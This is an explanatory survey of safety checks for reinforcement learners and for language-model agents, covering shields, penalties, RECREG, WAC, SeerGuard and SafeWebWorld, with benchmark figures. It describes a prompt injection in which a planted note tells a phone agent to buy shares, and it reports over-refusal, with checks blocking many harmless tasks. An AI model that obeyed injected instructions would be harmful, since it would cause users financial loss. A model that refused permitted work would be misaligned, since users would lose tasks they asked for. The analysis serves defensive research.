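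- Counter-example-guided policy optimisation (COPT) adds to the penalty by giving less weight to the rewards in simulated futures that contain a violation.

COPT is meant to reduce the weight of unsafe futures to zero, but with the published settings the weight falls only gradually as the number of unsafe states increases. A future with no unsafe states keeps about 72% of its weight, one with a single unsafe state keeps about half, and one with five keeps about 2%. The policy can therefore still learn to accept a brief violation in return for a large reward.

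The next table shows the return per episode at the end of training, followed by the total number of violations, as Goodall and Belardinelli report them. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Task and training length | AMBS + PENL | AMBS + PLPG | AMBS + COPT | LAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | 17.3; 9,354 | 17.8; 13,937 | 18.2; 10,766 | 19.2; 24,996 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million frames | 10.6; 29,720 | 10.3; 30,673 | 9.2; 30,839 | 15.8; 52,157 |
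| CarGoal1, 1 million frames | 8.9; 11,423 | 5.9; 13,236 | 6.0; 14,500 | 11.2; 28,639 |
| PointGoal1, 10 million frames | 16.6; 19,039 | 19.5; 17,049 | 18.7; 18,320 | 19.7; 46,153 |

The AMBS agents had 41% to 63% fewer violations than LAG. Their returns were 5% to 10% lower in the shorter PointGoal1 runs and 33% to 42% lower in PointGoal2, which has more obstacles and a larger area to cross. Their returns in PointGoal2 were still rising when training ended, so longer training might narrow the gap. In CarGoal1, where the vehicle is harder to steer, all the agents were unstable.

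The differences between the three penalties are less clear. After 1 million frames in PointGoal1, the 95% interval for PENL's violations runs from about 5,600 to 13,100, which includes COPT's average. In the long runs, PENL's return appeared to deteriorate while PLPG and COPT stayed more stable, but the intervals for the returns overlap.

These results also don't show how much of the improvement comes from the check itself. No agent in the comparison had the same fixed penalty without a check, and LAG had a looser target. It was allowed a discounted cost of 1, where each violation counts as 1, or roughly 3,000 violations per million steps. A lower limit might have reduced LAG's violations, but probably with some loss of return.

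If we treat the short PointGoal1 runs as the first tenth of the long ones, we can estimate how many of the long runs' violations came after that point.

| Agent | Violations in the first million frames | Average per million frames afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AMBS + PENL | 9,354 | 1,076 |
| AMBS + PLPG | 13,937 | 346 |
| AMBS + COPT | 10,766 | 839 |
| LAG | 24,996 | 2,351 |

About 82% of PLPG's violations would then fall in the first tenth of training. The later rate is a rough estimate and, given the spread between runs, could be anywhere from about 100 to 600. Early training is still clearly the most dangerous period for all four agents. A low violation rate after a million frames would be of little use if a real robot had to survive 10,000 violations to reach it.

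### What a rejected action should be worth

The designer can change the value that the learner records for a rejected action instead of adding a penalty. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for crossing the workshop, and each step reduces that reward by 5%. If we ignore falls, the 10-step ledge route is worth about 6 points and a 20-step detour about 3.6.

A learner that is never told about the rejection keeps valuing the ledge at 6 points and proposing it. Recovery RL, as Goodall and Belardinelli describe it, treats overrides as part of the environment and credits the proposed action with whatever happens next. If the backup policy takes the robot along the detour, proposing the ledge is worth 3.6 points, the same as proposing the detour. The learner then has no reason to prefer the detour, and if the check wrongly lets it onto the ledge even once, a successful crossing makes proposing the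 ledge look better again.

RECREG gives the rejected action a value of zero. The detour is then clearly better, so the task policy learns to choose it without being overridden. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, for small worlds, this rule leads to the highest-reward policy among those that use only permitted actions.

The proof requires that rewards are never negative. If the robot lost 1 point at each step instead, the detour would be worth less than zero and the rejected action would look best. The proof therefore doesn't cover MediaStreaming, a task in the *RECREG* experiments with negative returns, unless the designer first shifts the rewards to zero or above.

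### RECREG with known and learned models

In the 2026 *RECREG* paper, Goodall and Belardinelli tested their method on small grid worlds and control problems, with ten runs for each task. They compared it with Recovery RL and several methods that use penalties or constraints. RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all tasks. The exceptions were mainly in larger worlds, where it is harder to explore and to estimate the transition probabilities. The other methods were less consistent, and those that met the safety requirement often earned less reward.

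These measurements come from the last 100 episodes of training, so they are a fair test of the final behaviour but leave out the period when a learned model is least reliable. This omission matters less for the mode of RECREG that is given the transition probabilities, because its guarantee applies from the first episode. The mode that estimates the probabilities from counts has to collect enough experience before its guarantee applies.

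In a separate comparison with ProbShield, which divides a risk budget among possible next states, both methods had the true transition probabilities. The results therefore show how well the methods use their risk budgets, not how well they cope with model error. The table shows the average return, followed by the measured probability of a safe episode.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG | ProbShield |
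|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 96% | −21.4; 95.1% | −26.0; 99.0% |
| BridgeCrossing | 95% | 1.00; 100% | 0.93; 97.8% |
| ColourBombV2 | 99% | 26.3; 99.7% | 19.0; 98.5% |
| MiniPacman | 99% | 0.995; 99.7% | 0.966; 99.3% |

RECREG got higher returns than ProbShield in all four tasks, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to ProbShield's larger set of choices. RECREG was also safer in three of the tasks. In the fourth, MediaStreaming, it took about five times as much risk as ProbShield, which may explain part of its higher return there.

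RECREG in MediaStreaming and ProbShield in ColourBombV2 both fell slightly short of the required safety. If these figures also come from ten runs of 100 episodes, chance could explain both shortfalls. A method with a true risk of 4% would average 40 unsafe episodes in 1,000, with a standard error of about 6, so RECREG's 49 would not be very unusual. With the same number of episodes, RECREG's lack of unsafe episodes in BridgeCrossing supports only the claim that its risk there is below about 0.3%.

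For *Seaquest*, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, so the rollouts came from a learned latent model. They compared it with AMBS, LAG and plain DreamerV3 over five runs. In one experiment, the safety rules required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, keep enough oxygen and avoid being hit. In another, the submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG had the highest returns in both experiments and a low rate of violations.

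The 30-step rule is the more demanding test because it can force the submarine to interrupt a dive that is earning reward. A similar conflict caused trouble for AMBS in Safety Gym. The other rules mostly require what good play already involves, so even plain DreamerV3 had few violations. RECREG's advantage over AMBS could come from simulating the backup policy after the proposed action, or from how it trains the task policy. Comparing the two complete systems does not separate these effects.

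### How much the settings matter

Goodall and Belardinelli used the same AMBS settings in Safety Gym as in the Atari games. Their results therefore show how much the violation rate varies when the settings stay the same, but not how a different tolerance would affect safety or reward. The Safety Gym figures below are for the agent with the simple penalty.

| Task | Violations per 1,000 steps with AMBS |
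|---|---|
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 1.1 |
| *Assault* | 1.3 |
| PointGoal1, 10 million frames | 1.9 |
| *Seaquest* | 4.0 |
| *Double Dunk* | 6.6 |
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | 9.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.4 |
| *Enduro* | 13.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 19.8 |

The highest rate is 18 times the lowest. Training length explains part of this difference, since the rate in PointGoal1 was five times lower over the longer runs. The rest depends on the task and on how well the system learns it. A designer therefore can't use the tolerance to predict the violation rate during training, and has to measure it for each task.

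The bridge experiment with Bayesian transition counts varied the tolerance. With the strong prior, a stricter tolerance reduced unsafe entries without reducing crossings, because a learner that stays out of unsafe squares also reaches the other side more often. With the flat prior, a stricter tolerance led to more unsafe entries and fewer crossings per episode.

Jansen and colleagues varied where the shield was active. In their warehouse simulation, a forklift collects packages while avoiding other forklifts, especially in the crowded area near the exit. Without a shield, the forklift delivered all its packages in 16% of episodes and had an average score of −186. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised these figures to 31% and −28, and shielding eight crossings raised them to 71% and 420. Shielding more than eight made little further difference. A designer who knows where the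 dangerous places are can save a lot of computation by checking only there, but a learner that still has to discover them can't safely limit its checks in this way.

### Removing the check after training

The violation counts for AMBS and for the shield by Jansen and colleagues come from learners whose check was active, so they do not show how safely the task policy would behave alone. Goodall and Belardinelli note that a shielded system's safety depends entirely on the shield, whereas the safety of a learner trained under a cost constraint depends on its policy.

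Without a penalty, nothing trains the task policy in AMBS to be cautious. The check stops the robot from walking along the ledge during training, but the policy still selects that route. If an operator removed the check to save computing time, the robot would take the ledge on its next trip. A long record of safe behaviour could then mislead the operator into attributing the check's effect to the policy.

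The penalties in Safety Gym and the zero value in RECREG should reduce this dependence, because they teach the task policy to avoid actions the check would reject. However, the policy can learn only from dangers that the check or the safety labels identify, and it may still rely on the check in unfamiliar situations. The share of proposals that the check rejects late in training gives some indication of how much the policy still relies on it. At the extreme, the shield overrode every action of the one-legged robot described earlier, so the robot's safety record couldn't be used to judge its learned policy. A more direct test is to switch the check off in a protected setting and count the violations again.

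## Checking the actions of language-model agents with predicted outcomes

Developers now use large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, as agents that operate websites, phones and computers. The agent receives a task in ordinary language, along with a screenshot or the text of a page, and picks actions such as clicking a button or running a command. *R-WoM* (2025), which presents a planning method for these agents, notes that trial and error is impractical because many of their actions are irreversible or hard to undo.

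The simulation comes from a text world model, usually a language model that receives the current state and a proposed action and describes the result in words, such as the next page or the output of a command. A judge, often another language model, reads the description and decides whether the agent should execute, revise or drop the action.

### Gates, rankings and retries

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, sorts these checks by how strongly they intervene. The simplest is a gate, which allows a single action only if its predicted outcome looks good. *SafePred* (2026), a safety check for agents that use computers, includes such a gate and executes an action directly if the signal is "PASS". Other systems rank several candidates. One predicts a test report for each of several software patches and runs the real tests only on the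 patch with the best report. The strongest checks send all the candidates back if none is good enough.

*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes WAC, a web agent of this last kind. For each candidate action, WAC's world model describes the page one step later. The judge then scores the action 0 for expected failure of the task, 0.5 for expected partial completion and 1 for expected success. If no score reaches a set threshold, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions. If no action has reached the threshold after a maximum number of rounds, the agent executes the one with the highest score anyway, so WAC has no equivalent of the backup policy.

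WAC completed 24.5% of 233 tasks from the VisualWebArena benchmark, compared with 22.7% for an earlier agent that simulates actions but can't send them back to be retried, a difference of about four tasks. In a test with 56 tasks, adding only the retries raised successes from 18 to 19. These differences are too small to show a reliable benefit, and the tests measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

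### SeerGuard

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, built a check for phone agents that is aimed directly at harm. It works in two stages:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's instruction and refuses openly malicious requests.
2. Before each action, the same model receives the screenshot and the proposed action. It describes the next screen, gives a short reason and labels the action safe or unsafe.

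If the label is "safe", the agent acts. If it is "unsafe", SeerGuard blocks the action and the task ends. The model never produces a probability.

The second stage is necessary because a harmless instruction can lead to a harmful action. In one test, the user asked the agent to open a note-taking app that contained a planted instruction to buy 100 shares. An unmodified language model approved opening the trading app, while SeerGuard's model predicted a possible financial loss and rejected the action.

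Yu and colleagues tested the model's judgement on MobileRisk, which contains 102 recorded phone sessions with an unsafe step and 102 without one. The model detected 79% of the unsafe sessions, and 66% of its alarms were correct. These percentages correspond to 81 unsafe sessions caught, 21 missed, and false alarms in 41 (40%) of the safe sessions. A second table in the paper, which compares mixtures of training data, implies 45 false alarms for the same model.

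The detection rate probably overstates how much harm the model would prevent, because the alarm also has to come in time. Yu and colleagues measured timing with a score that is 1 for an alarm at the first unsafe step and falls to 0 for one five steps early or late. The model averaged 0.36, the best result in the comparison.

A model that predicts the next screen more accurately can still be worse at catching unsafe sessions. A model trained only to predict phone screens answered 71% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, slightly more than the 70% of the general model it came from. But it caught only 52 of the unsafe sessions, while the general model caught 65. SeerGuard's model, which also learned from safety examples, answered 76% of the questions correctly, and people answered 83%. Wang and colleagues also distinguish an incorrect prediction from an unsafe choice based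 on it.

Yu and colleagues measured SeerGuard's effect on whole tasks, using 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. They report weighted scores, from which we can calculate the underlying rates. The table shows each rate without and then with SeerGuard.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
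| Gemini 3.1 | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but it also stopped GPT-5.1 from completing more than a quarter of its harmless tasks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common high-risk tasks are. If 100 of 10,000 tasks are high-risk, SeerGuard would prevent about 25 harmful completions and cause about 2,700 harmless tasks to fail. To justify using it, a harmful completion would have to be more than 100 times as bad as a failed harmless task.

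Some of the false alarms may come from the training labels. One synthetic training example, for the task "Open the Amazon app and buy a white T-shirt", labels a click on the checkout button as an unauthorised payment and therefore unsafe, although the user asked for the purchase and the click only opens the payment page.

### One prediction or a hundred

SeerGuard and WAC make one prediction per action, so their checks resemble a risk check with a single rollout. Beside the ledge, where the model risk is 3.0%, a single rollout ends safely 97% of the time, so a robot that used only one would almost always walk.

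For example, an agent might try to free disk space by deleting a folder of temporary files. On 1 of every 50 machines, the folder is a link to the only copy of the company's backups, and the command destroys them. The agent has no information about which kind of machine it is on, so the true risk is 2%.

A text world model will probably predict the usual result, in which the command deletes the temporary files and frees disk space, and the judge will label this safe. The prediction is correct for 49 machines out of 50, but the judge would give the same label if the command were harmless on all 50. Even if the model sampled machine configurations at their true frequencies, a single prediction would miss the danger 98% of the time.

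Now suppose the agent requests 100 predictions. The result depends on what varies between them.

| How the 100 predictions vary | Expected number showing destruction | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, because the model always gives its most likely answer | 0 | 100% |
| The model fills in the configuration itself and imagines the link 1 time in 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| A program draws a configuration at its true frequency for each prediction | 2 | 13% |

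In the second row, the 100 predictions measure how often the model predicts a link, which depends on its training text and settings. The 0.1% is a model risk, so more predictions won't correct it. Only the third row estimates the true risk, and only if the model correctly predicts what the command does in each configuration. The remaining uncertainty is then sampling error.

If the designer has a list of all 50 configurations, simulating each one once is better than drawing them at random, because it is certain to include the destructive one. Better still, the agent could check whether the folder is a link before deleting anything. No number of predictions can establish whether the command is destructive on a particular machine, but this check can, and it does no harm.

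The judge's mistakes also distort the count. Suppose it recognises 80% of destructive outcomes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Of 100 predictions with 2 destructive outcomes, it would flag about 6.5 on average, more than three times the correct number. The designer can correct for known error rates, but small errors in those rates can change the result substantially. Using the true false-alarm rate of 5% gives a corrected estimate of 2%, while assuming 4% would give 3.3% and assuming 6% would give 0.7%.

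Computation is another reason to make only one prediction per action. SeerGuard's action check takes about 1.7 seconds and processes about 3,400 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Running a hundred such checks in sequence would take almost three minutes per action. Running them in parallel would save time but still require processing about 340,000 tokens.

### What a stated confidence means

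A designer might instead ask the judge how confident it is that an action is safe. The designer can treat an answer of 98% as a 2% risk estimate only after comparing such answers with real outcomes. In WAC, a score of 0.5 stands for partial completion of the task, so the scores aren't probabilities. They are also too coarse for fine adjustments to the threshold, since any threshold above 0.5 and up to 1 gives the same decisions.

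*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea et al., 2026) introduces the SafeWebWorld benchmark. For each case, a model receives a goal, a security policy, a web page and a proposed action. It predicts the outcome, names the relevant security evidence, and chooses whether to execute the action, ask the user or block it. The output also includes a risk number, which can only be 0, 0.8 or 1. Hu and colleagues describe this number as a code for the level of intervention, not a calibrated probability.

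People judged 86% of 3,000 outcomes predicted by ten models to be plausible. On the unsafe cases in the same sample, however, the predictions included only 23% to 38% of the evidence that mattered for the decision. For example, a model might correctly predict that a software update will install successfully but omit that the update comes from an unverified source, so a judge that sees only the prediction has no reason to reject the action.

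Hu and colleagues also tested three commercial models on 240 unsafe cases. GPT-5.6 chose to execute the action in 11% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 in 13% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4%. The models ran with different settings, so these figures don't rank them reliably. A low rate can also be misleading, because a model can achieve it by blocking too much. One smaller web model executed less than 0.1% of unsafe actions, but it blocked almost everything that wasn't clearly safe and never correctly chose to ask the user.

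Language models also assign a probability to each possible answer before they write one. Hu and colleagues took these probabilities from two models they had trained on security examples, and fitted a new rule for turning them into decisions. Average accuracy over the three decisions rose by 7 percentage points for one model and 29 for the other. This shows that a model's probabilities can contain useful information that its written answer leaves out.

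The improvement didn't extend to fine distinctions. In 30 sets of three matched cases, each with a different correct decision, a rule that combined both models' scores got all three right in only 9% of the sets. The rule was fitted to the benchmark's labels, not to how often harm occurred, so even a perfect fit would not make the scores risk estimates.

### Whether agents use a simulator well

Agents also face obstacles other than poor predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of the task environment as a simulator, so the agents could try an action there before taking it in the real task. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating rooms, and moving objects with a robot arm.

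With the simulator available, the average success rate fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for the other two. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every case, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of cases, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%, with a larger gain on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

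Forcing the agents to simulate before acting lowered success further. Agents that simulated more often also did worse, although difficult cases may have caused both the extra simulations and the failures. Some agents kept revising their plans without making progress. Others simulated only the option they already favoured and treated a plausible result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing the results.

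A fixed risk check avoids some of these problems because a program runs it before every action, so the agent can't skip it or explain away the result. But if a language model labels the outcomes, it can still misread them.

### From a verdict to a risk estimate

To turn such a check into a risk estimate, the designer must first define harm as an event that someone can verify. "Financial risk" is too vague, since SeerGuard's instructions list all purchases under that heading. "Money leaves the account without the user having approved the amount" is much better, because a program can compare the payment with the approval. The definition must also cover delayed effects. WAC and SeerGuard predict only one step ahead, so they can miss a deletion that causes the next nightly backup to fail.

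The predictions then have to vary the conditions that the agent can't see, such as file links, user permissions and other programs that react to a change. A company could sample these conditions from an inventory of its own machines, weighted by how common each configuration is. The model would still miss hazards from configurations that aren't in the inventory. The world model must also predict the consequences correctly for a given configuration. Li and colleagues cite evidence that current language models often fail to predict hidden chains of side effects in company systems.

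Finally, the designer has to compare the estimates with real outcomes. This is easier for software agents than for robots, because an engineer can copy a virtual machine, run the command there and delete the copy. If the estimates are accurate, about 20 of 1,000 runs with estimates near 2% should cause harm, give or take 4 or 5. As in the ledge example, the runs have to include rejected actions.

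If the engineer can copy the machine that the agent is about to change, the agent can test the command in the copy instead of relying on a language model's prediction. The text world model is most useful for what nobody can copy, such as another company's website or the person who receives a message. Real outcomes are also hardest to collect for actions that affect such things, so the estimates that matter most will usually be the least well calibrated.
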